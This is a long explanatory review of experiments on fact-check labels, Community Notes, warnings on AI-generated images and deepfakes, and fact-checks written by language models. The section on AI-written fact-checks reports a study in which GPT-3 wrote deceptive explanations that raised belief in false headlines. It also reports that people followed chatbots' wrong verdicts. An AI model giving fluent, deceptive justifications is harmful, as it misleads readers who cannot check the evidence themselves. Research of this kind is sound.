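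The harm may also be brief. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the added scepticism and the benefits had disappeared. Altay and colleagues found no significant effect of user corrections on belief in true posts, even immediately afterwards.

Including something true in a correction may help limit the doubt. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' last experiment, participants who saw only debunked myths about a topic later believed true statements about it less than if they had read nothing. This didn't happen when the researchers also confirmed some facts. The good note on the Eastbrook photograph likewise includes a fact, that the river really is under a flood warning today.

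Confirming true claims also had a large effect in the Olympic experiment. Three weeks after seeing a true claim confirmed, participants rated it 2.20 on average, where 1 means very accurate, compared with 3.40 for new true claims. Wack and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact-checks rather than familiarity. But participants had already seen the confirmed claims and not the new ones, and repetition alone makes claims seem truer. Repetition would add to the effect of confirming a true claim and reduce the effect of correcting a false one, which may partly explain why the effects of confirmations lasted so much better.

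### False posts without a label

A label on one false post may make other false posts look more credible. Someone who often sees labels might assume that fact-checkers have approved any post without one, when they haven't looked at it. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research on fact-checking, describes experiments in which this happened. The researchers who ran them called it the "implied truth effect".

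Altay and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Compared with the control group, belief in the uncorrected false posts was 0.04 points higher in the group that saw comments without a link and 0.06 points lower in the group that saw comments with one. Both differences could be due to chance.

An effect too small for that experiment to detect could still matter on a platform where most false posts have no warning. In NewsGuard's sample of election falsehoods on X, about 13 posts had no note for every post that had one. If a note lowered belief in one post by 0.6 points, a rise of about 0.05 points in belief in each of the 13 posts without notes would cancel the benefit.

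To reduce the risk, a platform can mark posts that fact-checkers have confirmed as true, which removed the effect in an earlier experiment that Wack and colleagues cite. It can also tell users that most posts without a note have not been checked. The risk does not justify leaving a known falsehood unlabelled, but a platform that labels only a few falsehoods should test what its users infer about the posts it leaves unlabelled.

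### Notes and reposting on X

Researchers can't randomly assign notes on X, so they compare posts with notes to similar posts without them. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used data on 237,677 posts. They used features such as topic and number of followers to match posts that had a displayed note with posts whose proposed notes never appeared, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups.

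Notes reduced reposts by an estimated 62.0%, with a larger effect on posts with pictures or video (64.4%) than on posts without (53.9%). Because reposting slows over time anyway, the estimate compares posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. For example, if a post falls from 100 reposts an hour to 30 after its note appears, while a similar post without a note falls from 100 to 80, the note's effect is the difference between 80 and 30, a reduction of 62.5%. The two groups may still have differed in some way the researchers didn't measure, such as how obviously false the posts were.

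The notes usually arrived late. Half of a typical post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within about six hours, but the median displayed note appeared after 18 hours. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% over the whole life of a post. This suggests that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note.

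Notes can therefore work on individual posts even though *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant drop in overall engagement. The delay can be worse in an emergency. *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by the disinformation research organisation ISD, sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Writing notes faster could help, but only if raters also respond sooner.

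Notes also seem to lead some people to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues report that authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of posts without one. The University of Rochester describes a study in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see it. Deleting a post stops it from spreading but also removes the note, so people who already saw the post may never learn it was wrong.

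Fact-checkers sometimes cite a figure from Meta as further evidence. According to *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, at least 53% of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe who were about to share a post decided not to after seeing a fact-checker's warning. But there was no control group. Some of those users would have changed their minds at any extra screen asking them to confirm, so the effect of the warning itself is probably smaller.

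None of these numbers measures belief. Someone may decide not to repost a photograph because a visible note would embarrass them, while still believing the caption. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, make the same point about sharing and engagement figures in general. To learn whether notes change beliefs on X, researchers would have to question users who saw a post with its note and comparable users who saw it without the note.

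### Why people trust notes more than flags

Drolsbach and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted each fact-check. On a scale from 0 to 1, Community Notes averaged 0.63, flags attributed to experts 0.59 and flags attributed to other users 0.57. People probably trusted the notes more because the notes explained what was wrong. Authorship by ordinary users doesn't explain the difference on its own, since flags attributed to other users scored lowest.

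The trust advantage of notes over expert flags was smallest among Trump supporters reading misleading posts that favoured their own side, where distrust is most likely to matter. They trusted a note only 2.3 percentage points more than an expert flag, compared with 6.4 points for Biden supporters reading posts that favoured theirs. All the notes in the experiment had reached helpful status on X, so an average note, or a draft that no one has rated, would probably earn less trust.

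## Experiments with warnings on false images

Labels lowered belief in false headlines by about 28% in Martel and Rand's experiments, but they might work less well on pictures. Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) give several reasons in *This photograph has been altered*. People take in pictures very quickly and remember them better than words. A photograph also looks like the event it supposedly records, and people expect news photographs to be unedited, so a photograph can seem to prove whatever claim appears beside it. In the made-up Eastbrook example, someone might remember the water in the high street long after forgetting the note that dated the picture to 2014.

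Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, tested whether more realistic pictures make false claims more believable. They showed 212 Americans 20 AI-generated images with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones, on subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. Participants rated how realistic each picture looked and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and later how much they believed the headline, all on scales from 0 to 10.

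For false headlines, each extra point in a picture's realism rating was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point in its evidence rating with 0.29. A picture rated three points higher on both would therefore be associated with about two points more belief. The researchers didn't assign these ratings at random, though, and someone who finds an event plausible may see a picture of it as more realistic for that reason.

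Corrections worked about equally well whether or not the picture was convincing. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 after participants read the corrections. Neither realism nor apparent evidence predicted how much belief remained, or how well people remembered the corrections a week later. But the corrections and the later questions appeared without the pictures, and the researchers told participants to base their answers on the corrections. On a social network, people would probably see the picture again each time someone reposted it.

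Looking closely at the pictures may also have helped. A separate group of 150 people, who hadn't rated the pictures first, believed the false headlines more (4.41 against 4.14) and the true ones about equally. Discernment was therefore 0.67 in the group that had rated the pictures and 0.37 in the group that hadn't. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to them, so this is weak evidence.

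### Doubting the picture or doubting the claim

Either the picture or the claim in a misleading post can be false without the other, so a good warning makes readers doubt only what is false.

| Post | Picture | Claim | What readers should doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old flood photograph of Eastbrook | Authentic | False | The claim |
| The AI image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody | Synthetic | True | The picture |
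| The AI image of a "migrant mob" in a Birmingham hospital | Synthetic | False | Both |

An experiment that measures only how credible readers find the picture can't show whether a warning on the Eastbrook post worked. If readers came to think the photograph was fake, the result would look like a success even though the photograph is real.

All the false pictures and videos in the experiments below were edited or AI-generated, so the experiments provide the least evidence about miscaptioned photographs, the most common kind of misleading image.

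### A gauge on edited photographs

Shen and colleagues found a large effect on trust in the picture. They faked three news photographs and showed each of 2,440 people one of them with a one-line caption. Some people also saw a "Picture-O-Meter", a gauge pointing to "Altered" or "Un-altered", with a sentence such as "The picture is fake and manipulated" but no supporting evidence.

People rated the pictures' credibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 3.69 without a label and 2.53 with the "Altered" label. The "Un-altered" label, which was wrong for all three pictures, left the rating almost unchanged at 3.72. People seem to have assumed the pictures were genuine unless they were told otherwise.

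People who rated the picture before seeing the "Altered" label lowered their rating by 0.83 points after seeing it, to about the same level as people who saw the picture and label together. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the false picture had no continued influence. But people saw the label only minutes after the picture, and the experiment didn't measure what they continued to believe about the event.

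### What the label says

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) also measured belief in a post's main claim. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. Most of the posts had a small banner under the image. Participants said whether they would share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

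In the first experiment, a banner labeling the image only as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" banner lowered it by 0.27, and a "False" banner that cited independent fact-checkers lowered it by 0.23. These effects are modest. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a reduction of 0.25 standard deviations is about 0.3 points.

In the second experiment, the researchers combined statements about how the image was made with a statement that it could mislead people. They also asked how credible the image itself was. The table shows the reductions, measured in standard deviations. The figures for the three single labels are calculated from the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report.

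| Label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the image |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Altered | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Could mislead | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Altered and could mislead | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The labels about how the image was made reduced trust in the image more than belief in the claim, while the "could mislead" label reduced both about equally. This pattern is tentative because the margins of error are around 0.1, but it makes sense, since knowing that a picture is synthetic gives a reader little information about whether the event happened. The combined labels had the largest effects on belief, although these were smaller than the effects of the separate labels added together.

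Even so, people who saw only the label "AI-generated" became more doubtful of the claim. Their doubt was justified, because every claim was misleading. With the Maduro image, the same inference would have led readers to doubt a real event. The experiments included no harmless AI images or true claims, so they can't show how often a plain AI label would mislead people in this way.

The plain AI label also had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share. It lowered willingness by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and both figures could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all clearly reduced it. A platform that wants fewer people to share a false image should probably say that the post is misleading, not only that AI made the image.

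### Who the label comes from

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the warning and kept its wording almost constant. They used Grok to make ten images for false claims, five about climate change and five about immigration. One showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another refugees pitching tents in a public park. In April 2025, 1,018 Dutch adults each saw a post with one of these images for at least 12 seconds.

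A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a label that began "Made with AI", "Flagged by independent fact-checkers" or "Readers added context", the heading X uses for Community Notes. All three labels continued with the same message, that the photo was made with AI and the claim was misleading. Participants then rated the photo's credibility and their agreement with the claim on scales from 1 to 7.

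| Label | Credibility of the picture | Agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Readers | 3.33 | 2.69 |

Every label lowered both ratings, but the differences between the four groups could be due to chance. With about 255 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, so Weikmann and colleagues go too far in concluding that labels were ineffective across the two topics. The AI label lowered agreement with the claim by about 0.12 standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues found a reduction of 0.14 for a similar label in their larger American experiment, so the two studies are compatible with the same small effect.

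The main analysis found no effect of any label for the climate posts. For the immigration posts, the readers' label clearly lowered agreement with the claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. The picture's credibility also fell, from 3.75 to 3.21, but this drop was just short of statistical significance. The readers' label didn't do significantly better than the other two labels, so these results aren't evidence that notes work better than fact-checks.

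The readers' label reduced the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views. The reduction grew by 0.29 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of such views. People with these views also found the pictures more credible initially, which left more room for a warning to work. They may also have felt less defensive about a correction from fellow users than about one from an institution. Consistent with this explanation, the label worked better among people who distrust fact-checkers.

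These results should be treated with caution because only about 130 people saw each version of the immigration posts, and the researchers tested many combinations of topic, label and attitude, some of which would look significant by chance. Drolsbach and colleagues' results for Trump supporters are in the opposite direction. The Dutch labels also didn't explain what was wrong, for example by describing what the Frisian Islands look like today. Such explanations are the main strength of real Community Notes.

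Such mixed results are typical. A meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation by the International Panel on the Information Environment combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, which summarises the meta-analysis, labels lowered credibility modestly on average, but the effect varied so much that platforms shouldn't rely on labels alone. Giving people corrective information before they saw the false content worked most consistently, with small to moderate effects in studies since 2020.

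The meta-analysis also found that people have become more sceptical of visual fakes over time. This may partly explain why the Dutch effects were much smaller than those in Shen and colleagues' older study. Shen and colleagues' participants rated unlabelled pictures about two thirds of the way up the credibility scale, while the Dutch participants rated theirs less than halfway up. The Dutch researchers had also removed the most convincing images after a pretest, so there was less trust for a label to reduce.

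### Viewers who know that a video is fake

People can accept that footage is fake and still use it as evidence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made deepfakes of two fictional people, a local official who admits to taking a bribe and a vegan influencer who admits to eating meat. Before the video, some viewers read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read no warning. A control group saw the bribery video with background noise covering the confession.

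The table gives the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession inaudible | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 175 people | 12.0% | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| Official, 275 people | 10.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Influencer, 223 people | not tested | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |

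The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the fake confession. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this, because 45% to 54% of the viewers who had read a warning and said the video was a deepfake still relied on it, depending on the experiment.

The strongest objection is that the scenario was fictional. Viewers knew only what the researchers showed them about the official, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Many viewers were also far from certain, since the average rating among those who were warned was close to "maybe yes".

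The general warning lowered viewers' belief in the official's guilt, even when the video was real, but didn't make them more likely to think that the deepfake was fake. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings, which may make people distrust authentic footage.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more people and a different story. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. Even together with a voiceover mentioning the witness's fraud convictions, the warning only roughly halved the video's effect on judgments of the politician's guilt.

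Some of that remaining influence may have been reasonable, because the warning described the content only as "likely to be false". Spearing and colleagues also suggest that viewers kept using the accusation because it named the only suspect, and the warning gave no other account of who was driving. Neither experiment tested a warning that supplied the true account.

A fake can also damage a person's reputation even if viewers don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe that footage of politicians was real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week. To measure the full effect of a warning, researchers would need to ask separately whether people believe the footage is real, whether they believe the event happened, and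 what they think of the person shown.

### Whether readers understand what was changed

Ahmed, Busireddy and Dey (2025), in *Enhancing Image Comprehension*, tested more directly whether a reader could tell someone else what is wrong with a picture, which belief ratings don't show. They chose 15 altered or AI-generated political images and wrote three explanations for each. One image showed the gun-control campaigner Emma González tearing up the US Constitution, but in the original photograph she was tearing up a shooting target.

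| Type | Explanation of the González image |
|---|---|
| Bare description | Somebody replaced the shooting target with the Constitution |
| Contrast | The same, plus why the forger chose the Constitution and not ordinary paper: to suggest that people against gun violence oppose it |
| Purpose | The same change, plus González's history as a campaigner and the forger's aim of countering it |

Ninety Americans, 30 for each type of explanation, looked through 45 posts on an imitation social network, with no time limit. Thirty of the posts were real, and the other 15 contained the false images with their explanations. Afterwards, without seeing the posts again, the participants answered questions about ten of the false images, including which part had been altered and why.

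The reported statistical test implies the following results, out of 300 answers for each type. A table in the paper gives slightly different counts, but the pattern is the same.

| Type | Failed to say what was altered | Could say what was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Bare description | 70 (23%) | 77% |
| Purpose | 49 (16%) | 84% |
| Contrast | 35 (12%) | 88% |

Context seems to help people remember what is wrong with a picture, but the effect is small. The paper calls it moderate and reports a Cramér's V of 0.327 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but its own figures give about 0.13. With only the bare description, people still answered correctly more than three quarters of the time.

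The 900 answers are also weaker evidence than they appear, because only 30 people answered for each type. The test treats every answer as independent, but each person gave ten. Three or four inattentive people who missed all ten questions could account for the whole gap of 35 failures between the bare description and the contrast.

Repetition may also have helped. In the González example, the contrast explanation mentions the Constitution four times, while each of the others mentions it once. A fairer test would compare explanations of equal length that repeat the key fact equally often. It would also include a group shown only a label, and a second round of questions for everyone after a few weeks, since all the answers in this study came from a single session.

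Participants who had read either of the longer explanations were much better at saying why somebody had altered the image than those who had read the bare description. Ahmed and colleagues scored these answers by how closely their wording matched the explanations, using cosine similarity. But the bare description gave no motive, so that group had to guess. People could also score well by repeating the motive that the researchers wrote down, whether or not it was the forger's real one. The results still show that readers absorb a stated motive.

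The researchers also asked whether people's opinions of the topic or politician had changed. Opinions changed in about 22% of answers after a bare description, 15% after a purpose explanation and 14% after a contrast. The researchers count stable opinions as a success because a fake picture shouldn't affect them. But in 81 cases, people said they had changed their minds because they had seen the image before and believed it. A change of opinion was probably the better outcome for one participant, who had believed that voter fraud took place in a presidential election and began to doubt this after reading about a faked picture of a ballot.

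### Explanations by models, crowd workers and journalism students

The researchers, not a model, wrote the explanations used in the comprehension test. In a second study, Ahmed and colleagues had 40 crowd workers, two graduate journalism students and three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) write contrast and purpose explanations for 13 of the images, after giving each writer two examples. Two other journalism students then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

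| | Crowd workers | Journalism students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 47 | 85 | 117 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.5 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| Clarity, compared with crowd workers | – | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Context, compared with crowd workers | – | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Language and structure, compared with crowd workers | – | +1.1 | +1.5 |

The models scored highest on all three criteria, although their lead over the students in clarity could be due to chance. The paper's text states that the students did slightly better on context, but the models have the higher score in its reported figures. The paper also gives identical figures for context and for explaining the motive, so one set may be a copying error.

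High ratings from journalism students don't mean that the models' explanations would work best on a social network. The models' explanations were more than twice as long as the crowd workers' and required nearly a university graduate's reading level. The rating criteria didn't include factual accuracy, and nobody tested whether ordinary readers understood or remembered the models' texts. The models are also old. Newer ones would probably write better, and a prompt could ask for 50 plain words. Evidence would still be a problem, as on X, where AI note writers had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content.

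### Pictures inside the correction

If false pictures are so memorable, corrections might also work better with pictures. *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments at Duke University that tested this, mostly on scientific misconceptions. One correction explained that encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, not the liver. Some people read only the text, while others also saw a picture of a liver, a liver with a red X, a brain, or a brain with a green tick.

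The pictures made no difference. The table shows how far belief in the false statements fell, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Text only | With a picture | With a picture and symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the myth, tested at once | 2.55 | 2.56 | 2.52 |
| Picture of the truth, tested at once | 2.39 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Picture of the myth, tested after two weeks | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.93 |

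None of the differences within a row was statistically significant. Belief in statements that the researchers left uncorrected fell by only 0.49 over the two weeks, so it was the text that reduced belief in the corrected ones. The researchers had worried that people shown the myth would remember the liver and forget that it was wrong, but there was no clear sign of this two weeks later.

These results apply to pictures that illustrate a statement without providing evidence for it, such as a drawing of a brain beside a statement about encephalitis. The original González photograph does provide evidence, because readers can see the shooting target in it, and a dated newspaper page with the Eastbrook photograph would show that the flood is an old one. Whitehead and colleagues didn't test pictures of that kind. Ahmed and colleagues had originals for nine of their 15 images and showed them beside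 the altered versions, but they didn't test the same explanations without the originals. We therefore still don't know whether the original photograph makes a written correction more effective.

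## When the fact-check is written by AI, and when it is wrong

Someone who reads a note under a photograph usually can't tell whether the note is right without repeating the research. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and a fluent explanation can make this more likely. Nearly all the evidence is about fact-checks of text. People in two of the experiments below saw news pictures beside the headlines, but the AI checked only the words. The other experiments used no pictures.

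### An early test in which AI fact-checks didn't help

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political news stories, half true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the stories. Others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, could click a button to reveal them, or saw fact-checks written by people.

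ChatGPT received the text of each headline and had to say whether it was likely to be true. These were its answers:

| | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines as false but only 15% of the true ones as true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" answers as wrong and reports an overall accuracy of 52%.

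People who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points. For sharing, the human fact-checks raised discernment by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's made almost no difference.

ChatGPT caught nearly every false headline but didn't help, mostly because of its effect on belief in six headlines. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 points. These were a fifth of the true headlines, so they lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points, which added 0.9 points to average belief in false headlines. Together, the six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment.

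The 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did little to make up for this. Human fact-checks helped mostly with true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT was accurate on the false headlines, where readers had less to gain. It rarely confirmed a true headline, probably because the true stories were more recent and described events that weren't in its training data.

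The experiment mainly compares clear, correct human fact-checks with AI fact-checks that were often uncertain or wrong, so it doesn't show that people trust human writers more than AI. The human fact-checks were always right, opened with a clear verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability. Their readers weren't told who had written them, and took part a year later than the other groups.

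When people had to click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened them were 29 points more likely than those who left them closed to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false. People may open a fact-check on a story they already believe, hoping for confirmation, and then ignore the answer, so the fact-checks probably didn't raise belief. A platform that shows warnings only to people who click a button can't assume that those people will accept them.

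### Stronger models help, but readers still follow their errors

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a much stronger system, a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then rated each headline again after asking the chatbot about it. The table shows the average change in trust for each experiment.

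| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Incorrect | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

The chatbot was right about 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the version and on whether the headline was true. If it judged 85% of true headlines and 90% of false ones correctly, and gave the opposite verdict on the rest, we can estimate its effect using the figures from the first experiment. Trust would change by 0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96 = +0.65 for true headlines and by 0.90 × (−0.78) + 0.10 × 0.45 = −0.66 for false ones. Discernment would rise by about 1.3 points, a large improvement.

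DeVerna and colleagues' main result therefore doesn't seem to hold for a model that can search and is usually right. Their finding that readers follow the model's mistakes still seems to hold, because a wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it.

The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the change may come from people feeling they were supposed to change their answers. The task also suited the chatbot, because He and colleagues told it to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible and took the false headlines from similar sites. A photograph posted an hour ago would not yet have a fact-check for the chatbot to cite.

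### Wrong verdicts with convincing reasons

A wrong verdict does more harm when it comes with reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same headlines. The 589 American participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's answer and could then change their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw the explanation. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

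One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The wrong explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. A reader could easily take these details as evidence that somebody had looked the story up.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The total of 2.44 points seems too large for a scale four points wide. The figures are regression coefficients, and those for true headlines may measure the difference from the effect on false ones. If so, belief in true headlines actually fell by about 1.0 points from the verdict and 0.4 from the explanation. Under either interpretation,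 the explanation made the effect of the wrong verdict 40% to 45% larger.

Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than right ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the wrong ones may have been more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people's first ratings were usually closer to the truth, so right explanations had less room to change them.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a wrong explanation. When the reasons in an explanation didn't support its verdict, even if they were true, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than with logically valid explanations.

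The researchers had selected the most relevant explanations and removed poor ones, so the experiment tested wrong explanations at their most convincing. Still, GPT-3, like MiniGPT-4 in Delvecchio and colleagues' system, had to justify a verdict it was given. The text defending the false caption about Pope Francis is a wrong explanation of this kind.

Even researchers can find it hard to tell which explanation is wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), tested trivia as well as headlines. One trivia example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are orange. This mistake is a reason to doubt the trivia results, but it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

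### Reading the evidence instead of an explanation

A system could also show readers the evidence it found and let them decide. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 written claims that other people had deliberately made difficult. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true, and it was right 78% of the time.

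People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The two kinds of help look equally accurate until the results are divided by whether GPT-3.5 was right:

| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
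|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Adding the passages helped a little, but not significantly. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but also made people less accurate when GPT-3.5 was right.

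These figures also show how accurate a model must be before its explanations are more useful than the passages. If the model is right in a share p of cases, the two are equal when:

87p + 35(1 − p) = 79p + 54(1 − p)

This gives p = 19/27, or about 70%. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly from explanations and 78% from passages.

The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that people would notice a better model's errors as often as they noticed GPT-3.5's. Among people who saw only the explanation, the most common reason for rejecting a wrong one, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said a claim about a man's death and burial was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Better models contradict themselves less often, so their errors may be harder to spot. The 70% figure is also only approximate, because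 each group had just 16 people.

### What readers use when the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight written claims, each with an AI verdict and a percentage for how certain the system was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

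Half of the verdicts were wrong. The table shows how often people used the AI's verdict.

| Explanation | When the verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The explanations pointed to particular passages in the evidence, which may have helped people notice when an explanation didn't match the evidence. Several participants said they had caught errors this way.

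People in this experiment accepted only about 36% of the wrong verdicts, while Si and colleagues' participants went along with 65% of the wrong explanations. Access to the evidence may have reduced overreliance, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. People could also easily avoid a decision by choosing "do more research", an option Si and colleagues' participants didn't have.

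People reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52%, the AI's verdict in 41% and its certainty in 31%. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Convenience probably explains much of the difference, but these participants were also paid to judge the AI, so a person scrolling through a social network would open fewer documents.

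People used the explanations partly as a substitute for reading the evidence. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. People who trusted the system more also relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. These correlations were small, but they suggest that readers who are more likely to accept a wrong explanation are also less likely to check it.

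The researchers left out the names of the sources so that familiar names wouldn't influence participants. Many participants wanted the names, and some treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. A warning should therefore name its sources, because readers may otherwise judge them by weaker clues.

### Whether to say that AI wrote the warning

People often think less of a text once they know AI wrote it, as studies cited by DeVerna and colleagues found in advertising and health communication. But they may still consider its content. Raters on X could see which notes came from an AI and still rated them helpful more often than human-written ones.

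Some people may prefer an AI source. He et al. cite an experiment in which, among people who distrust news organisations, warning labels attributed to AI lowered trust in false news more than labels from other sources did.

A reputation for political bias seems to matter more than AI authorship. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception, such as the supposed benefits of rent control, with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned participants that its training data favoured the other party's sources.

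He and colleagues built chatbots that were actually biased, telling each to take a left-wing or right-wing view and giving it search results only from news sites on that side. Most people noticed the bias, but it made little difference to how far they followed the verdicts. The exception was in the first experiment, where people who saw the chatbot as politically distant gained less trust in a true headline that suited the other party. An explicit warning about bias may do more damage than a bias people notice themselves, but the two studies used different topics and measured different things.

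None of these experiments put the same warning on the same picture and changed only the stated author. Until someone does, the evidence gives platforms little reason to hide AI authorship. Hiding it would also be risky, because readers who found out might trust the platform's other warnings less.

### A single warning or a conversation

A chatbot can answer the reader's own objections, which a fixed note can't do. In 2024, two experiments found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Chan and Albarracin reported a smaller effect in 2025, 0.39, for corrections alone on false claims about science. Part of the difference may be because everyone in the AI experiments believed the theory at the start, so their belief had further to fall.

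*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that examined why the conversations work. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the AI replied. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

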